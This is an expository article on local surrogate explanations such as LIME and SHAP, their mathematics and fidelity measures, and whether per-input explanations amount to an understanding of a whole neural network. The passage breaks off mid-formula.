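# Explaining a neural network one input at a time: local surrogate models and what they show about the whole network

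## Explaining one prediction with a simple substitute model

A local surrogate is a simple model that imitates a complex one near a single input. People build local surrogates for neural networks and other models that are too large to read directly, and read the surrogate instead. It might show, for example, that a bank's model rejected an applicant mostly because of existing debts, or that a spam filter caught a message because of four words in it. The two best-known methods are LIME, published in 2016, and SHAP, published in 2017. *From XAI to Stories* (2026) still lists them as the most widely adopted ways of explaining a model after it has been trained.

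Each of these explanations covers one prediction. A bank or a regulator usually wants to know something broader, such as whether the model treats two groups of applicants alike. A network in use may make millions of predictions. If each one has an accurate explanation, does anyone understand the network as a whole?

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced LIME, proposed showing people explanations of several representative predictions to help them understand the model as a whole. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) conjectures, by contrast, that a model can have useful local explanations at every input only if the model is already simple. It proves one version of this for tabular data. Knowing exactly what a single explanation contains helps show why both views can look reasonable.

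### One output and the whole function

A trained model is a function, a fixed rule that takes an input and returns an output. For a loan model, the input might be a list of numbers (income, debts, years at the current address) and the output might be a probability of default. We write x for the input, f for the function and f(x) for the output.

Anyone who has the model can compute f(x) for any input x, but there are too many inputs to check them all. Thirty yes-or-no features already allow more than a billion. The network's weights determine f completely, but there are far too many of them for a person to work out the network's behaviour by reading them.

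Explanations of a model f are usually labelled local or global. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Mumuni and Mumuni, 2025) defines a local explanation as one that accounts for an individual prediction and a global one as an account of the model's behaviour in general. For a loan model, a local explanation would give the reason f returned a particular number for one applicant x, while a global explanation might state that f never uses the applicant's postcode.

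"Postcode made no difference to this applicant" depends only on this applicant, but "The model never uses postcode" is false if changing the postcode would change the result for even one applicant. A loan model could ignore postcode for the very rich and the very poor but rely on it in between, and explanations drawn only from the two ends would miss this, however many there were. Ribeiro and colleagues wrote that a feature that matters a great deal overall may not matter near a particular input, and vice versa, so a surrogate that is faithful locally need not be faithful globally. A surrogate that matched the original model everywhere would also match it near each input, but for complex models nobody knows how to find one that a person could still read.

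### How LIME builds a surrogate

LIME stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. "Model-agnostic" means the method uses only the model's outputs, so it works the same way on a neural network, a random forest or anything else that turns inputs into numbers.

The method first converts the input into a form that a person can read. For a text, this is a list of its words, each marked 1 for present or 0 for absent, even if the model represents the text differently. For an image, it is a list of patches of similar pixels, each left unchanged or greyed out.

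Ribeiro and colleagues trained a support vector machine, a standard type of classifier, to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, then used LIME to explain why it had classified one particular post as it did. LIME makes thousands of copies of the post, each with a random selection of words deleted. It runs the classifier on every copy and records the predicted probability of one class. It then fits a linear model to these results, limiting how many words the model may use and giving more weight to copies that closely resemble the original. The explanation is a list of the words in the linear model with their coefficients. A positive coefficient means that the word pushed this post towards the chosen class.

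In symbols, the explanation of the prediction at x is the model g, out of a family G of readable models, that minimises

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g).

The first term is the loss, a measure of how badly g imitates f around x. For the linear version it is a weighted sum of squared errors over the altered copies z,

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²,

where z′ is the readable version of z, the list of ones and zeros. The weight πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²) is the proximity kernel. It equals 1 when z is identical to x and shrinks towards 0 as the distance D between them grows, and the width σ sets how fast it shrinks. The second term, Ω(g), is a penalty on complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues set it to zero for a model with at most K words and to infinity for anything longer, which amounts to a hard limit on length. Finding the best K words exactly is intractable, so LIME picks them with Lasso, a form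 of regression that drives weak coefficients to zero, and then sets their weights by ordinary least squares. With 5,000 altered copies, explaining one prediction of a forest of 1,000 decision trees took under three seconds on a laptop in 2016. An image network took about ten minutes.

The explanation of one prediction gave a reason to distrust the newsgroup classifier, even though it was right on 94% of the posts held back for testing. The words with the most weight included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. Ribeiro and colleagues then looked at the training data and found "Posting" in 22% of the examples, 99% of them in the atheism class. The local explanation led to a correct conclusion about the whole classifier by raising a suspicion, but the evidence that the problem was general came from counting words across the dataset.

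A user of LIME has to choose what counts as an absent feature, how to measure distance, how wide to make the kernel, and how many features to allow. These choices affect the explanation. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) derives a closed form for LIME's output on tables of numbers when the number of samples is large. If f is linear, LIME's coefficients are proportional to those of f, and features that f ignores get a weight of zero, up to sampling noise. The paper also shows, however, that a coefficient can cancel to zero at certain kernel widths. And if f bends sharply even close to x, there may be no faithful linear model to find, as Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge, though the linear model's error on the altered copies of x gives some warning of this.

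### The Shapley value and SHAP

SHAP comes from an economic question about how much of a group's earnings is due to each member, when no member could have earned the money alone. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed imagining that people join the group one at a time in a random order, and measuring how much the group's earnings rise when each person arrives. That rise depends on who is already there, so he averaged it over all possible orders. The average is the person's Shapley value, which Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random".

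If there are n players and v(S) is what a group S can earn, the value of player i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every group S that does not include i. The second bracket is the rise in earnings when i joins S. The first is the share of all orderings in which exactly the members of S arrive before i.

Many other rules for dividing the money are possible. The reason to choose the Shapley value is that it is the only rule that meets four conditions, a uniqueness theorem that Sarpong and Commey (2026) set out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. The shares must add up to what the full group earns. Two players who would add the same amount to every group must get the same share. A player who never adds anything must get nothing. If two games are combined into one, each player's share in the combined game must be the sum of their shares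 in the separate games. The proof uses simple games in which a fixed team earns 1 if all its members are present and 0 otherwise. In these games, the first three conditions require that outsiders get nothing and the team members split the 1 equally. Every other game is a weighted sum of games like this, so the last condition fixes the shares in all of them.

Sarpong and Commey credit Štrumbelj and Kononenko with applying this idea to individual predictions before SHAP existed. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, gave it the form and name still in use. The players are now the features of one input x, and the earnings are the model's output. A group S earns the average output of f when the features in S keep the values they have in x and the remaining features vary at random. This is the model's average output when no features are fixed, and f(x)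 when all of them are. The SHAP values divide the difference between those two numbers among the features.

The other features can "vary at random" in two ways. Lundberg and Lee define the average as conditional on the fixed features, so if income is fixed at a high value, the debts vary as they do among people with high incomes. This average is hard to estimate, so they approximate it by letting the other features vary independently of the fixed ones. Günther and colleagues describe this second version as the widely used one. The two versions agree when the features are independent, but they can give different SHAP values for the same prediction when the features are correlated.

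None of this looks much like fitting a substitute model. Lundberg and Lee's contribution was to show that it is one. Give each feature a switch zᵢ that is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is absent. The SHAP values are then the coefficients of a linear surrogate over the switches,

g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φₙzₙ,

with φ₀ equal to the average output. With every switch on, g gives exactly f(x), a property that Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. The same coefficients also come out of a LIME-style weighted regression, provided that the proximity kernel gives way to a particular formula, the Shapley kernel. This is convenient, because computing Shapley values exactly takes 2ⁿ evaluations of v, which is generally out of reach beyond about 20 features, whereas the regression can work from a sample.

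The Shapley kernel puts infinite weight on two cases, all features present and all features absent, and among the rest it gives more weight to cases near either extreme. Its weights therefore have little to do with closeness in the ordinary sense. They fall and then rise again as features are removed, whereas the weights of the LIME kernel for text only fall. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) defines a local explanation as a simple model together with the region of inputs where it is supposed to hold. The paper leaves SHAP out of this framework because it is unclear what SHAP's region would be.

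### Two correct explanations of the same output

A simple function shows how much the two kinds of explanation can differ. Let f(x1, x2) = x1·x2, where x1 and x2 are independent and uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. At the input (0.8, 0.5), the output is 0.4.

For the local linear surrogate, move the inputs a little, to 0.8 + a and 0.5 + b. Multiplying out gives

f = 0.4 + 0.5a + 0.8b + ab.

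The first three terms are linear. If the perturbations a and b are independent and symmetric around zero, the last term is uncorrelated with both of them and averages zero, so a least-squares fit simply drops it. In terms of the original inputs, what remains is

g(x1, x2) = 0.5·x1 + 0.8·x2 − 0.4.

The public version of LIME for tabular data would give different numbers because, as Garreau and von Luxburg explain, it divides each continuous feature into bins, four by default. Each coefficient then applies to a condition such as "x1 is above 0.5". The surrogate here uses the raw inputs, and in that setting LIME behaves much like methods that report the function's slope.

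SHAP uses the average output for each of the four groups of fixed inputs. With neither input fixed, the average is 0. Fixing only x1 at 0.8 leaves it at 0, because x2 is as often negative as positive, and fixing only x2 does the same. With both fixed, the output is 0.4. The value is 0 unless both inputs are fixed, so this is the team game from the uniqueness proof, scaled down to 0.4, and each input gets 0.2. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) derives the general rule that the Shapley value splits any term produced jointly by several features equally among them.

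The surrogate has slopes of 0.5 for x1 and 0.8 for x2, while SHAP gives both inputs a value of 0.2. Both calculations are correct, but they measure different things. The slope of 0.5 is the rate at which the output rises when x1 increases slightly and x2 stays fixed. For example, moving x1 from 0.8 to 0.9 raises the output from 0.40 to 0.45, as the surrogate predicts. This output is 0.4 above the average, and the SHAP value of 0.2 is the part of that difference credited to x1 having the value it has.

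Confusing the two leads to errors. At the input (−0.8, −0.5), the output is again 0.4 and the SHAP values are again 0.2 and 0.2. But the local surrogate there is −0.5·x1 − 0.8·x2 − 0.4, so raising either input lowers the output. Someone who took a positive SHAP value to mean that raising that feature raises the output would be wrong here, even though they would have been right at the first input.

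How much credit each feature receives also depends on the comparison point. Sarpong and Commey use the same function at the input (1, 1) with a different method, Integrated Gradients, which adds up slopes along a straight line from a chosen reference input. Starting from (0, 0), each feature receives half the credit. Starting from (1, 0), x2 receives all of it, since only x2 has changed. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) generalises this point by showing that eight popular methods, including LIME and the regression form of SHAP, all fit a simple model to f and differ only in the neighbourhood they use and how they measure error. It also proves that when f is more complex than the simple models available, an explanation that fits well in one neighbourhood always fits badly in some other, so Han and colleagues consider it futile to ask for the best explanation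 without specifying a neighbourhood.

Neither explanation shows that f multiplies its inputs, which is the most important fact about it. At (0.8, 0.5), the linear function 0.5·x1 + 0.8·x2 − 0.4 has the same output and slopes as the product, and another linear function, 0.25·x1 + 0.4·x2, has the same output and SHAP values. Someone who knows nothing about f except one of these explanations cannot tell whether it is a product or a weighted sum. Whether more explanations, however many, would settle the question depends on which inputs they explain and on what that person already knows about f.

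Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) use the same design for language models. In *Circuit Tracing*, they rewrite a model in more readable parts for one fixed prompt at a time. The rewritten version reproduces the original's outputs exactly on that prompt. They compare it to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function near one point and becomes less accurate farther away.

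## What understanding a whole network could mean

Whether many local explanations add up to an understanding of a network depends on what counts as understanding it. The field has no agreed answer, which Speith et al. describe as a roadblock to progress. At least four different things go by the name:

- A simpler model that reproduces the network's outputs. This is a global surrogate, and how good it is depends on the inputs it meets. A ten-line scorecard might agree with a bank's model on 97% of last year's applicants and on far fewer of next year's.
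- Knowledge of a property that holds for every input, such as that the bank's model never uses postcode, or that a higher income never lowers the score.
- A description of the mechanism, meaning the steps by which the network gets from input to output, where the same steps serve many inputs.
- A person's ability to predict what the network will do with an input they have not seen, which experimenters can measure by asking people to guess.

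We can have one of these without another. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives the example of models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Most of them use age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the data, but not race itself. A surrogate that does use race could therefore match their outputs well and still be wrong about the mechanism. Rudin thinks this happened when the news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. The linear model depended on race, and ProPublica concluded that COMPAS did too.

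A person can also know a mechanism and be unable to predict its results. Anyone who has learned long multiplication knows how a program could multiply two twenty-digit numbers and return the middle digit of the answer, but almost nobody could predict that digit without doing the calculation. A clerk who has watched a loan model for years may be able to predict its scores without knowing how it computes them. Someone who knows that a higher income never lowers the score can't work out from that alone what score a particular applicant will get.

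Someone can know exactly which function a network computes without knowing how the network computes it. If they found out that it computes x1·x2, they could use that formula in place of the network to predict any output. But the network might compute the product by squaring x1 + x2 and x1 − x2, subtracting the second square from the first and dividing by four.

### An exact explanation for every input

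Suppose someone has a list of exactly correct local explanations, one for every possible input. Do they understand the network?

Such a list exists for one common type of network, made of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, passes the result on if it is positive, and outputs zero otherwise. For a given input x, each unit is either on (positive) or off. While that pattern stays the same, the units that are on pass their sums along and the others contribute nothing, so the output is a weighted sum of weighted sums, which is a single linear function a·x + b. A network with N units has at most 2ᴺ on-off patterns, so it consists of finitely many linear pieces, and a linear surrogate fitted inside one piece has no error there.

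A small network shows what the list looks like. For x between 0 and 1, let

T(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½).

The function T takes two units. Its output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to ½, then falls back to 0 as x goes from ½ to 1. If that output goes into a second copy of T, the graph has four straight pieces with slopes 4, −4, 4 and −4. Every further copy doubles the number of pieces. Thirty copies need 60 units and produce 2³⁰ pieces, a little over a billion. The slope is 2³⁰ on half of them and −2³⁰ on the other half.

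Each entry on the list gives one of those slopes and a constant. The whole network can also be described in one line, as folding the interval in half, stretching it back to its full length, and repeating this thirty times. A reader going through the entries in order would soon notice that they alternate and might work out the folding from that pattern, but no single entry contains it.

The list lacks compression, since its billion entries are all separate. *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens* (2024) connects compression to an old idea in the philosophy of science, citing Friedman's view that science increases understanding by reducing the number of independent phenomena.

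In *The Limits of AI Explainability*, Rao (2025) measures a function's complexity by the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. At most 2ᵏ⁺¹ − 1 functions have a program of k bits or fewer. With thirty yes-or-no features, there are 2 to the power of about a billion ways to assign a yes or a no to every input, so almost none of these functions has a description much shorter than its full table of outputs. Rao also proves that any explanation significantly simpler than the model must differ from it on some inputs. This is nearly true by definition, because an explanation that agreed everywhere would be the same function, with the same complexity. The result leaves open how much shorter than the network's weights an exact description could be, and the folding network has a very short one.

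The list also lacks a rule for finding the entry that applies to a new input x. The right entry depends on the on-off pattern at x, and the obvious way to get that pattern is to run the network, which produces the output anyway. The list could include the boundaries of each piece, but then a user would have to search a billion entries for the piece that contains x.

A good objection to all this is that understanding a network could add nothing to a complete list of its inputs and outputs. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so every real network has finitely many possible inputs, and anyone with the complete list could work out the answer to any question about the network's outputs. For example, they could find out whether the model ever uses postcode by comparing entries that differ only in postcode.

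For a small domain, the objection is right about properties, because a computer can search a list of a billion entries and prove whether a property holds. But anyone can generate that list from the network's weights, so the weights already determine the same answers, and having them was not enough to understand the network. For larger domains, nobody could write the list down, because even black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels have about 10²³⁶ possible versions. Even a complete list would not reveal the mechanism, since two networks that compute the same function in different ways have the same list of outputs.

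### What global and local answers cost

If the list is too long to search, the alternative is to compute an answer directly from the model. In *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) worked out how hard this is for models with yes-or-no features and a yes-or-no output. Their main concept is the sufficient reason, a set of features whose values in one input guarantee the model's prediction, whatever the other features are. The set is a global sufficient reason if this is true for every input. For example, income and debts form a global sufficient reason if together they always decide the outcome.

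A feature is necessary for a prediction if every sufficient reason contains it, and redundant if removing it from any sufficient reason leaves a set that is still sufficient. It is globally necessary or redundant if this holds for every input. The table shows which version of each question, local or global, is harder to answer. "Easy" means that an algorithm can answer the question in polynomial time, so the running time does not grow exponentially with the number of features.

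| Question | Decision trees | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this set of features sufficient? | Both easy | Global harder | Equally hard |
| Is there a sufficient set of at most k features? | Local harder | Global harder | Local harder |
| Is this feature redundant? | Local harder | Equally hard | Local harder |
| Is this feature necessary? | Both easy | Both easy | Global harder |
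| If these features stay fixed, how often does the prediction stay the same? | Both easy | Equally hard | Equally hard |

LIME treats linear models as interpretable, and a single prediction from one is easy to explain. Each feature contributes its weight times its value, so an algorithm can pick out the features that determine the prediction. A global sufficient reason has to work for every combination of values, and finding one is hard.

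For trees and neural networks, finding the smallest sufficient set is harder for a single prediction than for the whole model. With n features, one prediction can have on the order of 2ⁿ/√n minimal sufficient sets, but Bassan and colleagues prove that the whole model has only one. That set contains exactly the features that change the output for at least one input. An algorithm can find it by testing the features one at a time, although each test is a hard problem for a neural network.

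The global question is easier partly because it is cruder, so its being easier doesn't mean that neural networks are easier to understand globally. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) point out in *Unifying Formal Explanations* that the unique minimal set may include every feature. "The model uses all thirty features" would then be a correct but nearly useless global explanation. *On the Complexity of Global Necessary Reasons to Explain Classification* (2025) uses "global sufficient reason" for something more informative, a condition that guarantees a particular output for every input that meets it, such as "the model approves everyone with savings". It lists how much computation it takes to find these conditions among the problems that still need systematic study.

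Wherever the table contrasts an easy version with a harder one, the difference depends on the assumption that P differs from NP, meaning that some problems whose solutions are easy to check are not easy to solve. Most computer scientists believe this, but it is unproven as of December 2026. The two "local harder" results for neural networks need a stronger assumption, about classes of problems above NP. That assumption is also unproven, since a proof of it would prove that P differs from NP.

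Bassan, Huang and Katz also study a looser requirement. A set of features qualifies if fixing their values preserves the prediction with at least a chosen probability when the other features vary at random. The local version applies this to one input, and the global version averages the probability over all inputs. For a fixed dataset, they show how to find a minimal global set in polynomial time, even for a neural network, while the local problem remains hard unless P = NP.

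A toy loan model shows why averaging helps. The model approves anyone who has savings or has no debts. Half of all applicants have savings and half have debts, independently. An applicant with both savings and debts is approved. If neither feature is fixed, a random applicant gets the same decision with probability 3/4. Fixing the debts lowers this to 1/2, and fixing the savings as well raises it to 1. Averaged over all applicants, the same steps give 0.625, 0.75 and 1. Fixing another feature can lower the probability for one applicant, but Bassan and colleagues prove that it never lowers the average. An algorithm can therefore start with all the features and drop them one by one. Once dropping any single remaining feature would take the average below the threshold, no smaller subset of those features meets the threshold either.

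The 2024 paper also directly links local explanations to a global one. A set of features is contrastive for an input if changing some or all of them can change the prediction. Bassan and colleagues prove that the smallest set sharing at least one feature with every contrastive set of every input is the smallest global sufficient reason. Combining local explanations therefore gives this global explanation exactly, but only if the collection is complete and includes, for example, the few applicants for whom postcode matters.

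All of these questions are about inputs and outputs. Finding mechanisms is computationally difficult in its own way, and *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024) notes that many proposed applications depend on whether finding circuits is feasible.

### Whether an approximation can give understanding

People mostly use surrogates that are only approximately right. Rudin argues against this when the stakes are high. An explanation that matched the model perfectly could replace it, so one that cannot replace the model must be wrong somewhere. A surrogate that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in one case out of ten, and the user does not know which. Rudin would call such surrogates "summaries of predictions" or "trends", and would rather use a model that people can read. For predicting rearrest, a list of three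 rules about age and past crimes was as accurate as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 factors.

Whether a surrogate with a known error rate of 10% is good enough depends on what someone wants to understand. A bank can use it to get a rough picture of its decisions across last year's applicants. But a rejected applicant can't rely on it to find the actual reason for the rejection, and a regulator can't rely on it to establish that the model never uses race.

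In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, Fleisher (2022) replies to Rudin and other critics. Fleisher accepts that surrogates compute something different from the original model and sometimes give different outputs, but argues that they can still provide real understanding. The ideal gas law falsely treats gas molecules as if they did not interact, yet students who learn it understand gases better. A standard model of why vampire bats share food assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually. Scientists call such deliberate falsehoods idealisations. Fleisher argues that LIME's falsehoods also aid understanding by making the model simple enough to follow, marking some features as unimportant by setting them to zero, and drawing attention to the pattern the user cares about.

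This convincingly answers the claim that a surrogate must be perfect to be useful. It helps less with understanding whole networks, because Fleisher's account concerns why a model made a particular decision. Fleisher also concedes that LIME and SHAP often seem to give conflicting explanations of the same prediction, and that successful uses may currently be rare.

Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, accepts the comparison with idealisation but finds that LIME and SHAP often fail as idealisations. Sullivan's example of a bad idealisation is a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution that assumed nitrogen from roads spread only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. The model put too much of the blame on farms, and the assumption was later dropped. Sullivan considers three tests for surrogates. The first is whether the surrogate gives the same output as the model for every input.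 In an experiment Sullivan cites, the best method reached only about 85% agreement. The second is whether the model's decision stays the same after removing the features the explanation treats as irrelevant. This is closer to what users want to know, but someone would have to check it separately for each decision, and Sullivan knew of no experiment that had done so. The third requires only that the probability of either kind of match be above some threshold. Sullivan thinks this could suit someone looking for bugs or bias in a model, but may not suit users who want the actual reason for a decision.

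Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, take up Fleisher's description of a surrogate as a model of a model. They argue that even a perfectly faithful explanation of a perfectly accurate network would not show how the world works, because the network may reach the right answers by a different process from the one it predicts. A network might diagnose a disease from a feature of a scan that plays no part in causing it. Scientists would need other evidence, such as an experiment, to find out whether the feature plays a part.

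Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2018), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, also compare surrogates to scientific models, but draw a more pessimistic conclusion than Fleisher. Newtonian physics is good enough for most engineering but fails at very large and very small scales, and engineers can use it safely because they know this. A surrogate's user likewise needs to know where it is reliable, where it fails and where nobody is sure, but Mittelstadt and colleagues found that the field generally avoided working this out. They expected most methods to produce explanations that are, at best, "locally reliable but globally misleading". *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) shows how this can happen with a curve in one variable, where linear fits centred on the same point slope upwards at one scale and downwards at another.

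Fleisher defends the gas law partly because its limits are well understood, which is the condition Mittelstadt and colleagues set, even though Fleisher thinks these worries about scientific models are mistaken. The law works at low pressure and high temperature, and anyone using it can measure both. LIME reports coefficients and how well they fit the altered copies of one input, but it doesn't show how far from that input they continue to hold.

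## Local fidelity and the region where it holds

People test how far from an input x a surrogate keeps working by running it and the original model on other inputs and comparing the outputs. The surrogate's local fidelity is how closely these outputs match. Several formulas measure it, and their results all depend on which inputs are compared.

### Measuring the match

The simplest formula averages the squared difference between the two outputs. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, writes it as

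D(g, f) = E[(g(X) − f(X))²],

where X is a random input from the neighbourhood and E is the average over all such inputs. Zero means a perfect match. The inputs for measuring fidelity need not come from the same distribution as the inputs for fitting the surrogate, and Burger treats the two as separate choices.

Local R² compares this error with how much the model's output varies in the neighbourhood:

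R² = 1 − D(g, f) / Var(f(X)).

R² equals 1 for a perfect match, 0 for a surrogate that does only as well as the best constant prediction, and less than 0 for one that does worse. For classifiers, researchers often use agreement, the share of inputs that both models put in the same class. Agreement ignores confidence, so probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 for the same class count as a match.

The product f = x1·x2 shows how much these measures can differ. At (0.8, 0.5), its local surrogate is 0.5·x1 + 0.8·x2 − 0.4. At (0, 0), the best linear surrogate is the constant 0. For each comparison in the table, the inputs are spread evenly over the stated range. "Agreement" is the share of inputs for which f and the surrogate are both positive or neither is positive.

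| Explained input | Inputs compared | Squared error | R² | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.5) | Each feature within 0.2 | 0.00018 | 0.985 | 100% |
| (0, 0) | Each feature within 0.2 | 0.00018 | 0 | 50% |
| (0.8, 0.5) | Both features from −1 to 1 | 0.57 | −4.1 | 65% |

The first two rows have the same squared error because both surrogates leave out the product of the two small changes. That product accounts for a tiny part of f's variation near (0.8, 0.5) but all of it near (0, 0). The surrogate at (0, 0) therefore captures none of that variation, even though its error never exceeds 0.04. Judged by squared error alone, both explanations would seem excellent.

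The first and third rows use the same surrogate on different inputs, but in the third it does much worse than a constant prediction. A fidelity score therefore means little without the neighbourhood over which it was measured.

### Close to the input and further away

Burger looked for this effect in the half-moons dataset, a toy problem with two classes of points that form interlocking crescents. A small neural network learned to tell the crescents apart. Burger picked 50 inputs on the border, where the network's probability was close to one half, scattered 3,000 random points around each one, and fitted a logistic surrogate to these points. This is a linear model with its output squeezed into a probability. The average squared error was 0.0536 on 4,500 fresh points from the same distribution, but about twice as high, 0.1094, on those within 0.3 of the explained input.

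The overall figure is an average over regions, weighted by the number of points in each. Only 4.3% of the points were within 0.3 of the input, while 78.3% were more than 0.7 away, where the error was 0.0437. The average therefore mostly reflected the surrogate's performance far from the input. More features would make this worse. With the same kind of noise in ten dimensions instead of two, fewer than two points in a billion would land within 0.3 of the input.

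Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018) had found the same weakness in LIME eight years earlier, in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*. They used LIME to explain a random forest trained on the half-moons data, then measured how well the surrogate agreed with the forest inside circles of increasing radius around the explained point. Agreement was lower in the small circles than in the large ones. LIME's linear boundaries for three points in different parts of the data had similar slopes, although the forest's boundary ran in a different direction near each point.

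Laugel and colleagues blamed LIME's sampling. For tables of numbers, LIME drew its altered inputs from the whole range of the data, regardless of x, and used the kernel only to weight them. Features that mattered across the dataset could then mask those that mattered only near x. Narrowing the kernel raised the average agreement score from 0.89 to 0.96 on the half-moons, but only from 0.67 to 0.70 on a credit dataset. Sampling around the nearest point on the model's border worked better, scoring 0.97 on the half-moons and 0.85 on the credit dataset.

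A kernel can also be too narrow. *S-LIME* (Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues, 2022) reports that, for a random forest trained on a wine dataset, every LIME coefficient was zero at a kernel width of 0.1. At that width, the kernel formula gives a sample 0.5 away from x a weight of exp(−25), about one in 70 billion. Nearly all the weight therefore falls on x itself, and a single point contains no information about which features matter.

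Their fix was to draw the samples at a distance that matches the width and weight them all equally. The coefficients then approach the slopes of f at x as the width shrinks. This doesn't help with random forests, because their output is flat between thresholds and the slopes there are zero. It doesn't work for text either, because a word is either present or absent.

Newer methods sample near x, and some also use more flexible surrogates. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (Shrestha, Dubey and Liu, 2025) introduced HF-LIME, which samples from a ball around x and fits a piecewise linear model, so a feature's slope can change along its range. In tests on five tabular datasets, with three types of model and six kernel widths, its root mean squared error was on average 64.8% lower than LIME's. LEMON, a 2023 method with the same sampling but a linear surrogate, had already cut LIME's error by 47%, so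 better sampling seems to account for much of the gain. LEMON also beat HF-LIME in a few tests.

The width still mattered a great deal. For a neural network trained on credit data, HF-LIME's error was 0.009 at a width of 0.1 and 0.308 at LIME's default width, which is about 2.9 for that dataset. Plain LIME's error at the narrow width was 0.032, well below HF-LIME's error at the default width. But a low error at a narrow width is weak evidence by itself, because an explanation of all zeros also has a low error where the model's output barely changes, as with the product function at (0, 0).

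R² avoids that problem. In *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026) used it to compare three surrogates for a neural network with four hidden layers. Their own surrogate starts as a decision tree fitted to the samples around x. They then replace the tree's yes-or-no splits with gradual transitions and adjust these to match the network more closely. Their surrogate had the best R² on seven of eight datasets, including the first four in this table.

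| Dataset | Linear surrogate | Decision tree | Neural decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Housing | 0.297 | 0.890 | 0.960 |
| Diabetes | 0.886 | 0.562 | 0.920 |
| Breast Cancer | 0.527 | 0.686 | 0.785 |
| Digits | 0.243 | 0.440 | 0.577 |
| Ames Housing | 0.865 | 0.506 | 0.713 |

No surrogate matched the network well on every dataset. For Digits, the best one accounted for less than 60% of the variation in the network's output around an input, and for Ames Housing the linear model did best. When Bouyahia and Kalogeratos explained the same Digits inputs repeatedly with new random samples, the similarity between the explanations (1 means identical in direction) was 0.980 for the linear surrogate but 0.816 for the more flexible neural tree. A tree with gradual splits is also harder to read than a short list of coefficients, and continuing to add flexibility to improve the match would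 eventually produce a second model that needed explaining.

### Artificial inputs and real ones

All of these scores come from artificial inputs, and many artificial inputs could never occur. Burger added random noise to five numerical features of people in a US census dataset. About 73% of the results were impossible, mostly because the capital gain or capital loss was negative. The dataset records these as separate amounts that are never below zero. If both are zero for the explained person, noise makes each one negative half the time, so at least one is negative 75% of the time. Noise that preserved the correlations between features did no better.

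Preserving correlations does help with a different problem, combinations that are possible but very unusual. In a breast-cancer dataset, the mean radius and mean perimeter of cell nuclei are almost perfectly correlated. A test that would flag about 10% of real cases as unlike the rest of the data flagged 66% of the pairs generated with independent noise and 12% of those generated with noise that kept the correlation.

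A surrogate fitted to unrealistic inputs can do badly on real ones. Burger explained a random forest's predictions for 250 census records using six features, and tested each surrogate on the 50 most similar real records not used in fitting. LIME's squared error averaged 0.0172, compared with 0.0064 for surrogates fitted to real records resampled from near the one being explained. LIME's standard settings can therefore fit real neighbours worse than a simple alternative, though the test doesn't prove that realism made the difference, because LIME's samples were also more spread out.

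The same experiment showed that two explanations can match the model almost equally well and still disagree about which feature matters most. Burger tried five versions of the resampling, some of which shuffled features to break the links between them. All five had nearly the same error on real records, between 0.0064 and 0.0066. But the most important feature differed from the one in the unshuffled version in up to 20% of cases, and drawing a new sample was enough to change it in 8%.

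Artificial inputs are appropriate when the goal is to learn how a model would react to strange data. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) recommends that people who use perturbation-based surrogates report the distribution of the perturbations, describe the region where the explanation is valid, and check a measure of fit such as R² in that region.

### What an exact match guarantees

SHAP has no kernel width to choose, but its local accuracy property guarantees a match only at the explained input. For the product function at (0.8, 0.5), the output is 0.4. When only x2 is switched off, SHAP's surrogate gives 0.2 while the average output of f is 0, so the error is half the original output. An exact match at one input is easy to get, since a constant equal to f(x) also has it. SHAP also does not specify a region, so the explanation does not identify any other inputs where it should hold.

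LIME doesn't guarantee that its surrogate matches the model even at x itself. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026), in *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, found that LIME's surrogates systematically failed to reproduce f(x). Their own method requires the surrogate to match the model at x and to use at most k features. For models with yes-or-no features, it defines the neighbourhood explicitly by flipping each feature of x independently with probability 1/(1 + e^σ), so a larger σ keeps the samples closer to x.

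Koriche and colleagues then ask about something that a reader might reasonably infer from a linear explanation, namely that inputs with the same weighted sum as x get roughly the same output from the model. They measure how wrong this is by the average squared difference between f(z) and f(x) over such inputs z. They prove that this error is at most

(1 + e^(−σ))ᵏ

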